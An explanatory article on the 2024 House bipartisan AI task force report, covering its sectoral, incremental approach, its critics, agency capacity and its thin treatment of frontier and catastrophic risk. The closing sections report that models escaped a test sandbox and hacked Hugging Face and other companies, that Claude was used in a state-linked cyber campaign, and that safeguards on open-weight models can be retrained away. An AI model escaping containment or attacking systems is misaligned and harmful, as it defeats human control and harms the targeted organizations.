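# The 2024 House Bipartisan Task Force Report on Artificial Intelligence

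## What was the task force, and what did it produce?

The *Bipartisan House Task Force Report on Artificial Intelligence* is a book-length set of policy advice that 24 members of the US House of Representatives, 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats, delivered to their leaders on December 17, 2024. It advises Congress to leave most regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) to the agencies that already oversee fields such as medicine and finance, and to add new law in small steps. The report has no legal force, but it records what members of both parties could agree on at the end of 2024, and some of them have since drawn legislation from it.

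### Creation, members and method

Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, and Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic minority leader, created the task force on February 20, 2024. Congress had spent a year on high-level forums and AI bills without passing much, as Reuters noted in *US House forms AI task force as legislative push stalls* (2024). The two leaders wanted the group to explore how the United States could keep its lead in AI and which "guardrails" might protect the country against "current and emerging threats", according to the announcement from the Office of Speaker Mike Johnson (2024).

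GZERO Media reported in *House launches bipartisan AI task force* that the task force would set out principles and broad recommendations but would not write legislation. Bills in the House normally pass through standing committees, each with jurisdiction over certain subjects, and a task force of this kind cannot send a bill to the floor.

Each leader appointed twelve members from committees whose work involves AI. The chair, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, holds a graduate degree in AI and spent decades running a technology company, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Leader Obernolte to Steer Policy Push in Incoming Congress* (2025). The co-chair, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, studied computer science and had led an earlier, stalled attempt to regulate the industry. The other 22 ranged politically from Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, on the left of the Democratic Party, to Eric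 Burlison of the conservative House Freedom Caucus. A few had relevant training, including Ami Bera, a physician, and Bill Foster, a physicist.

The task force met 25 times in 2024, according to The Ripon Society's *Obernolte, Bera Discuss Future of AI, Bipartisan Task Force* (2025). Its members represented 20 House committees and held roundtables and discussions with more than 100 experts from industry, universities, government and civil society, according to the Office of Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Advance American Leadership* (2026). The members consulted the committees of jurisdiction as they wrote, and the report reflects this in its chapters on agriculture, small business, financial services, and education and the workforce, each of which matches the jurisdiction of a House committee.

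### Why the members wanted consensus, and what it cost

The task force was evenly split between the parties, so it could adopt little that either one refused. Its members also expected later Congresses to do the legislating, and a report that only one party supported would have been of little use after the next election. Obernolte told the Ripon Society, a policy group with Republican roots, that they had written the report as "a checklist for future congresses". Lieu was more guarded in his statement in the Office of Hakeem Jeffries' *House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Delivers Report* (2024). He called the report "only the first step" and conceded that, with AI changing so fast, "we don't know what we don't know".

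The members reached agreement by leaving out detail. In February the leaders had promised "bipartisan policy proposals" alongside principles and recommendations, but their joint release in December mentioned only the principles and recommendations. Axios (2024) reported from the launch that the members disagreed over the language of particular bills and that trying to name any became counterproductive. They broadly agreed, for instance, that someone should reduce harms such as bias in automated decisions, but not on how. Obernolte played this down, telling reporters that Congress had "some runway" to work through such issues.

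The report also left out members' own bills. Yvette Clarke, a New York Democrat on the task force, had sponsored the Algorithmic Accountability Act, which would require companies to report assessments of bias to the Federal Trade Commission, the main federal consumer-protection agency. The task force made a much vaguer recommendation, that Congress explore transparency for people affected by AI decisions. The report also omitted Obernolte and Lieu's AI Grand Challenges Act, which would reward researchers who solve set problems in fields such as health, although the task force did recommend that Congress look for ways to speed up scientific discovery with AI.

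A later account seems to conflict with this. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat on the task force, recalled in May 2025 that all 24 members had endorsed 14 specific proposals, and Nextgov's *House AI Task Force member optimistic Congress will move on group’s recs* (2025) described the report itself as endorsing more than a dozen bills. Axios is probably more reliable on what the report says, since its reporter wrote on the day of publication and listed bills that the report left out. Beyer may have meant an endorsement the members gave outside the report.

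### How the report is organized

Seven principles stand at the front. In slightly shortened form they are:

1. Identify whether AI has made an issue new, changed an old one, or left it much as it was.
2. Promote AI innovation.
3. Protect against AI risks and harms.
4. Have government lead through its own responsible use of AI.
5. Keep regulation sectoral.
6. Take an incremental approach.
7. Keep humans at the center of AI policy.

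Fifteen chapters follow: government use; federal preemption of state law; data privacy; national security; research, development and standards; civil rights and civil liberties; education and workforce; intellectual property; content authenticity; open and closed systems; energy usage and data centers; small business; agriculture; healthcare; and financial services. There is no separate chapter on the most capable AI models, which the members discussed mainly under other headings.

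*Sectoral regulation*, a term that recurs throughout the debate over the report, means leaving AI to the agencies that already oversee each field, instead of passing one AI law or creating one AI regulator. For example, the Food and Drug Administration would continue to judge medical devices that contain AI, and banking regulators would continue to supervise banks that use it. According to the Ripon Society, Obernolte defended this approach by arguing that risk depends on use, since software that would be unacceptably dangerous in a medical device may be harmless in a video game, and that existing regulators know their own fields. He contrasted it with the European Union's AI Act, which sets common rules across many fields, and called the European approach wrong. He also disputed the belief that AI is unregulated in the United States, saying that sectoral regulators were already dealing with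 it.

*Federal preemption* means federal law overriding state law on the same subject. The issue arises when states legislate before Congress does, as they had begun to do with AI. Bera, speaking at the same event as Obernolte, preferred a federal framework to "50 different states", but the full task force did not recommend preemption.

Each chapter opens with background, followed by key findings, which are what the members believed to be true, and recommendations for what Congress should do. In the chapter on preemption, for instance, the members found that Congress could use preemption for several different purposes and that preemption raises complex legal and policy questions. They recommended a study of the AI regulations that already apply across sectors.

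The report's findings and recommendations are not binding. A recommendation becomes law only if both chambers pass a bill containing it and the bill survives any veto. Federal agencies may adopt ideas from the report where existing law gives them the power, and states and companies may adopt them too, but none of them has to.

### How many recommendations, and how strong?

Published summaries agree that the report contains 66 key findings, but they differ on the number of recommendations. The Computing Research Association's *Bipartisan House Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Releases Wide-Ranging Policy Report* (2024) and Iyer and Hendrix's collection of expert responses, *Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report* (2024), both give 89. The American National Standards Institute's *House AI Task Force Report Offers Recommendations for AI Policy* (2024) gives 85.

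The report gives the number of recommendations as 89 in its introduction and 85 in the co-chairs' opening letter. The list in the overview also appears to have 85, so that number is better supported. The higher one may be left over from an earlier draft. Obernolte's "over 80" is consistent with either.

Reported page counts also vary. Nextgov and *Unpacking the Final Report of the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI* (Kudrin, Lorch and Ghaffari-Tabrizi, 2025) gave 273, while Iyer and Hendrix gave 253. The most likely explanation is that the lower figure leaves out the front matter.

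Most of the report's recommendations call on Congress to support, encourage, promote, explore or study something. For example, the members wanted Congress to explore transparency for people affected by AI decisions, encourage agencies to use AI to cut bureaucracy, and examine export controls, which limit what American companies may sell abroad. Congress could act on any of these by holding a hearing or sending a letter, without creating new legal duties.

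Few of the recommendations call for a binding rule. One that does would *require* federal agencies to notify people of AI's role in governmental functions. Other verbs are harder to classify. The members recommended that Congress *ensure* that privacy laws apply generally and do not single out particular technologies. This specifies the form such laws should take, but not what rights people would have under them or whether Congress should pass a new privacy law at all.

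This makes the report hard to use as a checklist. A future Congress could easily tell whether it had passed a notification rule for agencies, but it would have more trouble deciding when it had finished exploring transparency. Two members could also back opposed bills while both claiming to follow the same recommendation. The loose wording helped 24 members with very different politics endorse one report, but it also left the hardest choices to later lawmakers.

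### Between two administrations

The report appeared in the last weeks of Joe Biden's presidency, while his October 2023 Executive Order 14110 was still in force. The order gave federal agencies a long list of tasks on AI and required developers of the most powerful models to share safety-test results with the government. Republicans had promised to repeal it and were preparing to take full control of Congress and the White House in January, as Bloomberg Government noted in *AI Innovation, Guardrails Outlined in Bipartisan House Roadmap* (2024). The task force met Donald Trump's transition team the week before publication. Axios reported that, with power about to change hands, there was little incentive to pass any AI legislation before the new year.

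Four senators, two from each party, led by then Majority Leader Chuck Schumer, released a Senate AI roadmap in May 2024. CRA called the House report similar, and both documents are bipartisan advice that left committees to write the laws. They differ on funding. The senators backed at least $32 billion a year in federal spending on AI outside defense. At the House launch, Obernolte acknowledged that regulators' resources included funding, but thought that many departments "have the resources that they need already". At the time, Congress was preparing a stopgap budget that, according to Axios, would keep key technology agencies underfunded.

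The task force did not continue into the new Congress, which convened on January 3, 2025. Obernolte had been discussing its future with Johnson since before the report was published, and he wanted to turn it into a select committee, which the House creates to handle a particular subject. He reasoned that AI policy involves nearly every committee, so someone had to coordinate the work. In a February 2025 interview for FedScoop's *California Republican looks to codify NAIRR, establish select committee on AI*, he acknowledged resistance from existing committees and said he would settle for a working group or another task force so long as the House had "some kind of nucleus". Bera said members of both parties were still pressing for a successor. House leaders had not created one by late May, although Beyer told GovExec, Nextgov's parent company, that both Republicans and Democrats were encouraging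 Johnson to do so.

In December 2025 Jeffries gave up on a joint body and announced a commission for House Democrats alone, with Lieu among its co-chairs. In a statement that the Office of Zoe Lofgren published as *Leader Jeffries Announces New House Democratic Commission on AI* (2025), Jeffries charged that Republicans had "abandoned" the task force. The charge is too broad, because Obernolte had publicly campaigned for a successor and other Republicans had lobbied the Speaker for one. Obernolte and Lieu kept working together, and when they introduced a joint AI bill in April 2026, Lieu's office described them as the task force's "former heads".

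## How does the report's sector-by-sector approach work?

Together, the report's opening principles form a procedure for handling any AI problem. Congress asks what AI has changed, turns to the agency that already oversees the field, and writes new law only where that agency lacks the power to act.

### The novelty test

The *novelty test* sorts issues by how much AI has changed them. Some are, in the members' words, "truly new for AI due to capabilities that did not previously exist", and may need new laws. Others existed before, but AI has made them easier or more common, so lawmakers have to check whether the old rules still work. AI has changed the rest very little, and existing law should continue to cover them. The test is meant to keep Congress from passing new laws against things that are already illegal.

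The members compared AI image manipulation with Photoshop, the image-editing program. People could doctor photographs long before generative AI, but a good forgery took skill and time. An AI tool can now produce one in seconds for someone with no training, so laws that were adequate for a few skilled forgers may be inadequate when millions of people can make fakes.

Suppose a bank uses an AI tool to decide who gets a loan, and the tool rejects Black applicants more often than white applicants with similar finances. Lenders discriminated long before AI, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids such discrimination whatever method they use. The act also requires lenders to give rejected applicants specific reasons. Under the novelty test, Congress would not need a new AI law here, although regulators might need help examining the tool.

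The test leads to a different result for sexual deepfakes, fake nude or sexual images of real people. Sharing intimate images without consent was an old harm, and most states had laws against it. But legislators had written many of those laws with real photographs in mind, and AI let a teenager make a fake from a classmate's ordinary portrait. A narrow statute could close this gap in the law, as Congress tried to do with the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025.

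People can disagree about how to classify an issue. In a reaction collected by Iyer and Hendrix, Laura MacCleery of UnidosUS, a Latino civil-rights organization, argued that AI unfairness goes beyond historical forms of discrimination because AI systems can develop "unexpected, and even arbitrary, preferences". For example, a lending model might give applicants lower scores because of the hour at which they apply. Fair-lending law protects people on listed grounds such as race, sex and age, but not the hour of application. If MacCleery is right, the lending tool raises both an old problem that existing law covers and a newer one that it mostly does not.

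People can also mistake an issue for a new one when existing law already covers it. For example, a federal appeals court held in 2022 that the existing Patent Act requires a human inventor, so an AI system can't be the inventor on a patent.

### Existing agencies with shared expertise

Sectoral regulators may lack the technical expertise to oversee AI. A bank examiner, for example, may understand lending law thoroughly but not know how to test a machine-learning model. Hiring a full AI staff at every agency would be slow and expensive, and the agencies would have to compete with technology companies for the same people.

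The task force proposed sharing expertise and testing tools across the government. Much of this work falls to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurement methods and voluntary standards but does not regulate companies. If NIST developed a reliable test for whether a model makes more errors for one group of people than another, a bank examiner could use it on a lending tool and a medical-device reviewer on diagnostic software. Each agency would still decide what error rate was acceptable in its own field.

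Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favors light regulation, particularly liked the task force's support for industry-led testing and metrics. He complained that current evaluations often depend more on "vibes" than on verifiable results. His complaint also points to a weakness in the plan, since agencies cannot share good tests until someone develops them.

Some problems, such as market concentration, cut across sectors. Courtney Radsch of the Center for Journalism and Liberty was surprised that the task force left competition policy to an appendix of topics for future work, when a handful of companies dominate the chips, computing power, data and talent that AI requires. Radsch's colleague Claire Kelloway found the same omission in the agriculture chapter. Kelloway argued that large agribusinesses control much of the data behind AI tools for farmers and profit when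 those tools recommend their own products. An agriculture regulator might miss this conflict of interest, which a competition regulator would recognize.

### Small steps and demonstrable harms

The members preferred narrow laws that later Congresses could correct or extend, because AI was changing too fast for them to expect Congress to write one lasting law. A mistake in a narrow law does less damage, and lawmakers can learn from it before they write the next one. This approach is slower, so a harm may become widespread before Congress addresses it.

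The members were also wary of legislating against harms that had not yet appeared. This is clearest in the chapter on content authenticity, which covers ways of showing where an image, video or recording came from, such as watermarks and signed records of a file's origin. The members found no single best technical solution. They recommended that Congress address "demonstrable" harms from synthetic content rather than "speculative" ones.

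Chilson saw a preference for addressing demonstrable harms throughout the report and praised the members for rejecting "AI doom" scenarios. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) also welcomed this focus. Broad laws against synthetic media can easily restrict satire and other lawful speech, which the ACLU defends. Venzke also thought that AI was already harming people through discrimination and surveillance, so a focus on demonstrated harms would make those a high priority.

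The two men could agree because the word "demonstrable" doesn't specify how much evidence Congress needs or who has to gather it. MacCleery warned of unfair outcomes that are "both undetected and uncorrected". A rejected borrower, for example, sees only one decision and cannot tell whether the lender's model is unfair to a whole group. Venzke wanted the government to build the means to monitor AI harms. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency that advises the president on technology policy, had recommended this. Without some way to monitor harms, Congress could conclude that there were none simply because no one had looked for them.

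### National security

The national security chapter has five findings, mostly about military adoption of AI. The members called AI "a critical component of national security", found that rival countries were adopting it for military use, and thought it could greatly improve the Pentagon's routine business processes. Kudrin and colleagues described the whole report's guidance as focused on "the global race for leadership in AI innovation", which fits this chapter especially well.

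The four recommendations are mainly about oversight, training and international cooperation. The Washington Times (2024) reported that the members wanted "robust oversight" of Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons, with the House Armed Services Committee taking a leading role in hearings. That policy requires weapon designs to allow commanders "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not ban autonomous weapons. Because it is a Pentagon directive, a later defense secretary could rewrite it without Congress's approval, so hearings are one of the few checks on it.

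The members also supported human control of any nuclear launch. This was easy to agree on because it was already American policy, and Congress put a similar statement into the annual defense act that Biden signed the following week. But Kate Brennan of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, pointed out that the act also contained many provisions to speed up military use of AI. She argued that the report, too, favored adopting AI in fields where few laws restricted it.

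### Research

The federal government spent $2.9 billion on AI research in 2023, according to the report. The Senate roadmap's yearly spending target was about eleven times as large, although it covered more than research. The House members said earlier federal spending on basic research had made the current advances possible, and they wanted that spending to continue.

The task force also backed the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a shared pool of computing power, data and models for academics. The National Science Foundation had begun a pilot in January 2024. Training a large model costs far more than a university department can afford, so without shared computing, most academics can study advanced AI only through the access companies choose to sell or give them. NAIRR would let them do more independent work, including the research on testing that sectoral regulators need.

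### Energy

Demand for electricity from data centers, which house the computers that run AI, was rising quickly when the task force wrote the report. The report gives an estimate of 50 gigawatt-hours for training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. That is about as much electricity as 4,700 American homes use in a year. The estimate covers only training, and a model also uses electricity every time someone asks it a question.

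Training one model is still a small part of national electricity demand, and the larger issue is how much data centers use in total. Three days after the report came out, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that data centers of all kinds had used 4.4 percent of US electricity in 2023 and could use between 6.7 and 12 percent by 2028. That wide range helps explain why the members asked for better tracking and forecasts of data-center power use.

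When a utility builds a power line for a data center, it can charge the data center or spread the cost across all its customers' bills. The task force recommended that those who benefit from new infrastructure pay most of the cost. This is one of the report's more definite recommendations, but Congress cannot easily carry it out alone because the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission oversees interstate transmission and wholesale power, while state commissions set the rates that households pay. People can also disagree about who benefits, since a new line for a data center may make the grid more reliable for its neighbors.

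### Civil rights

The civil rights chapter has two findings and five recommendations. The members found that improper use of AI can break the law and deprive people of important rights, and that understanding a model's flaws can help prevent this. According to Venzke, they traced discrimination to a system's design, its training data or mistakes by the people using it, and recognized the risks of facial recognition in police work.

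The report's main safeguard is human review, with people actively looking for errors and correcting them when AI plays a part in a highly consequential decision. The report also calls for agencies to guard against discriminatory uses, regulators to have suitable tools and expertise, and Congress to support technical standards and explore transparency.

Human review can fail if the reviewer approves whatever the software suggests. A caseworker who has two minutes for each file and cannot see the model's reasons will catch few errors. The members' use of the word "actively" suggests that they saw this danger, but they did not say how much time, information or authority a reviewer should have.

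The remaining chapters also generally support adoption and leave oversight to existing institutions. The members relied on current regulators for oversight in health care and finance. In farming and small business, they worried more about access to AI than about its dangers. They were inclined to let the courts decide pending intellectual property cases first.

### Too little protection or sensible restraint?

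Civil-rights groups were pleased that both parties had acknowledged AI discrimination, but they wanted firmer action. Maya Wiley of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, who had spoken to the task force as an expert, called for regular testing and a ban on biased AI. Access Now, a digital-rights group, wanted companies to assess an algorithm's likely effects before using it on people. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law urged Congress to pass the AI Civil Rights Act, a bill that would require independent audits.

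Amina Fazlullah of Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children's use of technology, objected to the sector-by-sector approach. Sectoral regulators mostly act after something has gone wrong, and Fazlullah wanted developers to build in safety from the start. Fazlullah argued that Congress had also waited to act on social media, and that the harms were now plain. The comparison is a fair warning about delay, but it is inexact because a 1996 law known as Section 230 shields social-media companies from most lawsuits over what their users post, while a bank that uses an AI lending tool remains fully subject to lending law.

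Business groups and free-market think tanks were happier with the report. Jordan Crenshaw, in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Applauds Bipartisan House Task Force Report on AI* (2024), said it closely matched the Chamber's own call for a "sector-specific, risk-based approach". Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that generally opposes broad technology regulation, praised it for avoiding "sweeping mandates or untested ideas". He also thought it set out precisely what to regulate, who should do it and how, but the members worded most of their recommendations too loosely for that.

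Lieu presented the report as a basis for both innovation and "appropriate guardrails", in a statement carried by Insurance Journal's *US House Task Force Releases ‘Blueprint’ for Federal AI Responsibility* (2024). Obernolte said that AI is "already largely regulated" and argued that law should target outcomes, because such rules will not go out of date when the technology changes. A law against fraud, for example, should apply whether or not the fraudster used AI.

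This argument is good for crimes such as fraud, where victims usually find out that they have lost money. It is weaker for hidden discrimination, which may go undiscovered unless the law requires someone to test for it. The critics' demand for testing is therefore compatible with much of Obernolte's position. For example, the law could keep the existing ban on discrimination and also require lenders to check whether their software complies.

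### Did the agencies have the staff and powers?

Some agencies could regulate AI under existing laws. By July 2025, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorized more than 1,200 medical devices with AI, all under statutes that Congress wrote for medical devices in general.

Other agencies' legal authority was less certain even before the report appeared. In June 2024 the Supreme Court ended *Chevron* deference, the practice by which judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. A court is now more likely to disagree with an agency's reading when the agency applies a decades-old statute to a new kind of software.

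Staffing then became a serious problem. In February 2025 the FDA dismissed some of its medical-device staff, including AI specialists, and within days asked some of them to return. The next month, the Department of Health and Human Services announced that it would cut about 3,500 FDA jobs but said the cuts would spare device reviewers.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, one of the main agencies that would examine the lending tool described above, fared worse. In April 2025 its leaders tried to dismiss nearly 1,500 of its about 1,700 employees, but litigation delayed the plan. In July Congress cut the limit on the bureau's funding by almost half. A federal judge later rejected the bureau's argument that the Federal Reserve had no money it could lawfully provide, and the bureau asked the Fed for new funding in January 2026.

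Agencies also became less willing to use the powers they had. In April 2025 Trump ordered them to give low priority to cases of *disparate impact*, in which a practice disadvantages a group without any intent to discriminate. Such cases are especially important for AI because a lending model has no intentions, and it can disadvantage Black applicants without any record of their race by relying on a correlated factor, such as where they live. In November the bureau proposed to stop recognizing disparate-impact claims under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which would handle similar complaints about hiring software, told its staff to close its disparate-impact cases.

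In July 2025, Massachusetts showed that the older laws could still work when its attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student-loan company. The state claimed that Earnest's AI lending model put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage and that the company had failed to test for this. Massachusetts relied on existing consumer-protection and fair-lending law, much as the novelty test would suggest, but a state official brought the case while federal agencies were retreating from the same legal theory.

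A sectoral regulator can also loosen its rules without new legislation. In January 2026, the FDA issued guidance that narrowed its oversight of some software that advises doctors. Supporters of the sectoral approach could reasonably see this as an expert agency adjusting to experience. But how well people are protected from AI in a given field can also change a good deal with the agency's leadership.

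A single AI regulator might not have done better. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2010 as a specialist agency and funded it outside the annual budget to protect it from political pressure, but it was still cut back in 2025. A legal duty to test AI systems, which states or private citizens could enforce in court, would have depended less on who ran the agencies.

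## What does the report say about the most capable models and catastrophic risk?

The task force wrote little about *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. It wrote even less about *catastrophic risk*, the risk of harm on a very large scale, such as mass deaths from a weapon built with AI help or from people losing control of an AI system. Most of what the members did write is in the chapters on research and on open and closed systems. The word "catastrophic" appears only once, in a footnote, according to the Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Commends the Release of the Bipartisan AI Task Force's Landmark Report* (2024). The center, an advocacy group that wanted laws against catastrophic AI risks, also objected that the report does not discuss AI agents escaping human control. (An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on its own.)

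The task force's two chairs had spoken very differently about catastrophic risk. Lieu had signed a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and he was still concerned about it in June 2024, according to Roll Call's *Downplaying AI's existential risks is a fatal error, some say* (2024). Obernolte thought decades of science fiction had distorted public fears. In WTOP's *Road to Responsible AI* (2024), he predicted that the average American, asked about AI's worst dangers, would describe an army of evil robots from a *Terminator* film. This difference may help explain why the report, which needed both men's approval, has so little on the subject.

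### Testing and the AI Safety Institute

In the research chapter, the members referred to "theoretical safety concerns" and mentioned work on catastrophic risk only in a footnote. They gave more attention to evaluation, or testing what a model can do and how it fails, and found that many evaluations lack a rigorous method. For example, a developer might announce that its model refuses 99 percent of dangerous requests. That figure is weak evidence of safety if the model complies when a request is slightly reworded, or if the developer chose requests that the model had already learned to refuse. A model may also fail a test for a dangerous ability only because the testers did not know how to elicit that ability.

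The chapter also describes the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration set up inside NIST in November 2023 to test advanced models. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed in August 2024 to give it access to major new models before and after release. The agreements were voluntary, and the institute could not stop a company from releasing a model that did badly in its tests.

In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The administration told the center to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, but gave it no power to block the release of a model. The task force had also used the word "demonstrable" to describe the harms it wanted Congress to address first.

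### Open-weight models and marginal risk

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, which determine its behavior. Some companies keep their models' weights secret and let people use the models only through a website or a paid connection. The developer of an *open-weight model* publishes the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run and alter the model.

A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own computers without sending patient records to an AI company. But the developer cannot see what users do with the model or recall the weights once people have downloaded them. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, explained in 2024 that users can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards, which takes far less skill and computing power than building a new one. People can get around the safeguards on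 closed models too, but the company can watch for this and close their accounts.

The report values open models as a source of innovation and judges their dangers by *marginal risk*, the risk that a technology adds to what is already possible with existing tools. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 1,000 people a year attempt some kind of attack, and 20 of them succeed using search engines and textbooks. If they can also use a closed model, 24 succeed, and if someone then publishes an open-weight model, 25 do. The open-weight model's marginal risk is one attack a year, not 25. Few people would want to restrict the model if each attack costs somebody $1,000, but almost everyone would if each attack could kill 100,000 people.

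The result depends heavily on what the model is compared with. Suppose there are 25 successful attacks a year, and every year a slightly better open-weight model comes out and adds one more to the annual total. After 20 years the total is 45, though no single release looked much worse than the last. NTIA's method can miss this kind of increase because it counted only the risk that a new model adds beyond that of models already released. The agency had a practical reason for this, since nobody can withdraw the old models. It also warned that the existence of unsafe models does not make it wise to release another.

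In July 2024, NTIA's *Open Model Weights Report* found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions on open-weight models were warranted or that they would never be appropriate. Five months later, the task force concluded that there was "no reason" to restrict these models at present, although more powerful systems might need a different approach. Both positions meant leaving the models unrestricted for the time being and continuing to monitor them, but the task force expressed more confidence than NTIA, which had said it did not know. Uncertainty about how dangerous a model is can itself be a reason for care when its release is irreversible.

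A larger problem is that NTIA assessed marginal risk to answer a narrow question. Biden's executive order had asked the agency about open weights in particular, so it set aside any risk that open and closed models pose equally. This was sensible for NTIA because the order's requirement to report safety-test results covered powerful models in general. The task force's report has no equivalent chapter on powerful models in general, and comparing open models with closed ones would not reveal whether both could help someone build a weapon. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which also ended the reporting requirement.

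### Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons

The members gave more specific advice on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. They wanted Congress to restrict the physical tools for an attack rather than information that people can already get without AI. Someone who wants to make a dangerous virus, for example, needs materials and a laboratory as well as instructions. Many companies make DNA to order, and Congress could require them to check what each customer is buying. These checks would work equally well whether an attacker learned from a chatbot or at a university. Federal policy at the time covered only buyers with federal research funding.

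Early experiments supported the members' view that AI added little. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), Mouton, Lucas and Guest of the RAND Corporation asked teams to plan an attack on paper. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had a language model. Expert judges found no statistically significant difference between the two groups' plans. OpenAI ran a similar test of GPT-4 with 50 biologists and 50 students and found slight improvements that could have been due to chance.

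Jason Green-Lowe, director of the Center for AI Policy, criticized the members for implicitly assuming that AI would never be able to "effectively coach" terrorists or rogue states in building such weapons. Laboratory work often fails for reasons that no manual mentions, and an experienced colleague can look at a bad result and suggest what went wrong. A model that can coach a beginner in this way provides help that the beginner could not have found online. The members' advice would allow restrictions on such coaching, but they did not say how Congress would know that a model had begun to provide it.

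Models became much better at this kind of problem in 2025. *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting et al., 2025) contains difficult questions about troubleshooting laboratory work. Expert virologists correctly answered about 22 percent of questions in their own specialties, while OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44 percent. In May 2025, Anthropic added stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would help someone with basic technical training make a CBRN weapon. OpenAI took similar precautions with ChatGPT agent in July.

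An AI model that scores well on a test may still not help a beginner much in the laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial that Active Site, a research group, ran with 153 novices in the summer of 2025. Some participants attempted a series of laboratory tasks with AI models, and others with only the internet. About 5 percent of the AI group completed the core series, against nearly 7 percent of the internet group, a difference that could have been due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but those differences could also have been due to chance.

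This is the best direct measurement of marginal risk in biology, and it supports the task force's view. But so few people in either group finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect, and the participants used models from mid-2025, which are far weaker than those of late 2026. The participants were also novices, and a trained biologist might gain more or less from the same model.

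The advice to control physical tools has held up better than the assumption behind it. DNA screening is useful however much people can learn from a model, and it becomes more important as expertise becomes easier to get. But relying on screening alone would be risky, since an attacker may find a careless supplier.

### Cyberattacks

The members called advanced AI-enabled cyberattacks "largely speculative", but this was out of date within a year. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers it believed worked for the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organizations and broken into a few. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work and that people stepped in for a handful of decisions.

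According to an article posted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, OpenAI disclosed in 2026 that its models had escaped from a sandbox (an isolated testing system) and breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Anthropic and Meta then had incidents in which models hacked other companies during cybersecurity tests.

These incidents happened in testing and were far from catastrophic, but they are relevant to the loss of human control, which the members left out of the report. A sandbox is supposed to contain a model whatever it tries to do, and OpenAI's did not. The incidents also show the weakness of discussing frontier models mainly in a chapter on openness. Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their leading models secret, so restricting open-weight models would not have prevented the Chinese campaign or the breach of Hugging Face.

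According to NTIA's *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, open-weight models were likely to match the abilities of leading closed ones "within months or years", so tests of closed models could give early warning about open ones. By late 2026, open models were only months behind.

A developer can try to make an open-weight model safer by leaving dangerous material out of its training data. O'Brien and colleagues, in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), trained small models without text on dangerous biology and found that the models still lacked this knowledge even after considerable retraining on such text. This does not fully solve the problem, because a user can still give the model the missing documents. The method may also work less well against cyberattacks, which depend more on general programming skill than on specialized facts.

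The same abilities help defenders, who need to find flaws in their software before attackers do. In an open letter in August 2026, Microsoft (2026) argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that open-weight models let many independent teams find and fix weaknesses. It added that attackers can also breach or misuse closed models, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. Microsoft has a commercial interest in open models, since it sells the computing power customers use to run them. Its argument is still a good one in cybersecurity, where a company can often repair a flaw within days of learning about it. It is much weaker for biological weapons, because a vaccine takes months to develop and distribute.

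### Was it reasonable to wait?

The first argument for the task force's restraint was how little anyone knew. Obernolte said at the launch that it would be foolish to think Congress knew enough "to pass one big bill next month" and be finished. NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, praised this as humility and contrasted it with the "hubris" of other governments. In a reaction collected by Iyer and Hendrix, Alondra Nelson of the Center for American Progress, who had worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, also approved of judging open models by evidence.

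Premature rules also had drawbacks. In September 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. Many supporters of open models had opposed the bill because they feared that developers would be liable for what other people did with altered copies. Alliance for the Future, a group that campaigns against restrictions on AI, welcomed the task force's report as a sign of openness to continued research and open-source publishing. In From the New World's *House AI Task Force Signals Bright Future for Open Source, Little Tech*, the group called the findings on open-source AI and small business "excellent" for people building new things.

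Some critics of the technology industry also had other priorities. Laura MacCleery of UnidosUS argued that the real "x-risk", or existential risk, came from weak data privacy, which exposes the public to manipulation and surveillance. People who shared this view would have seen a long chapter on rogue AI as a distraction.

These arguments are weaker if a mistake can't be corrected in time. NTIA acknowledged that evidence to justify restricting a model might appear only after its release. Waiting for that evidence is tolerable if the first harm is small, since regulators can learn from it, but the first harm from a biological weapon could be a pandemic. A California State Assembly paper described the same difficulty by comparing frontier models with automated decision systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The harms of automated decision systems are common and concrete, while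 the paper called those of frontier models "speculative and remote" but possibly catastrophic. A legislature that acts only on demonstrated harms will always address automated decision systems before frontier models.

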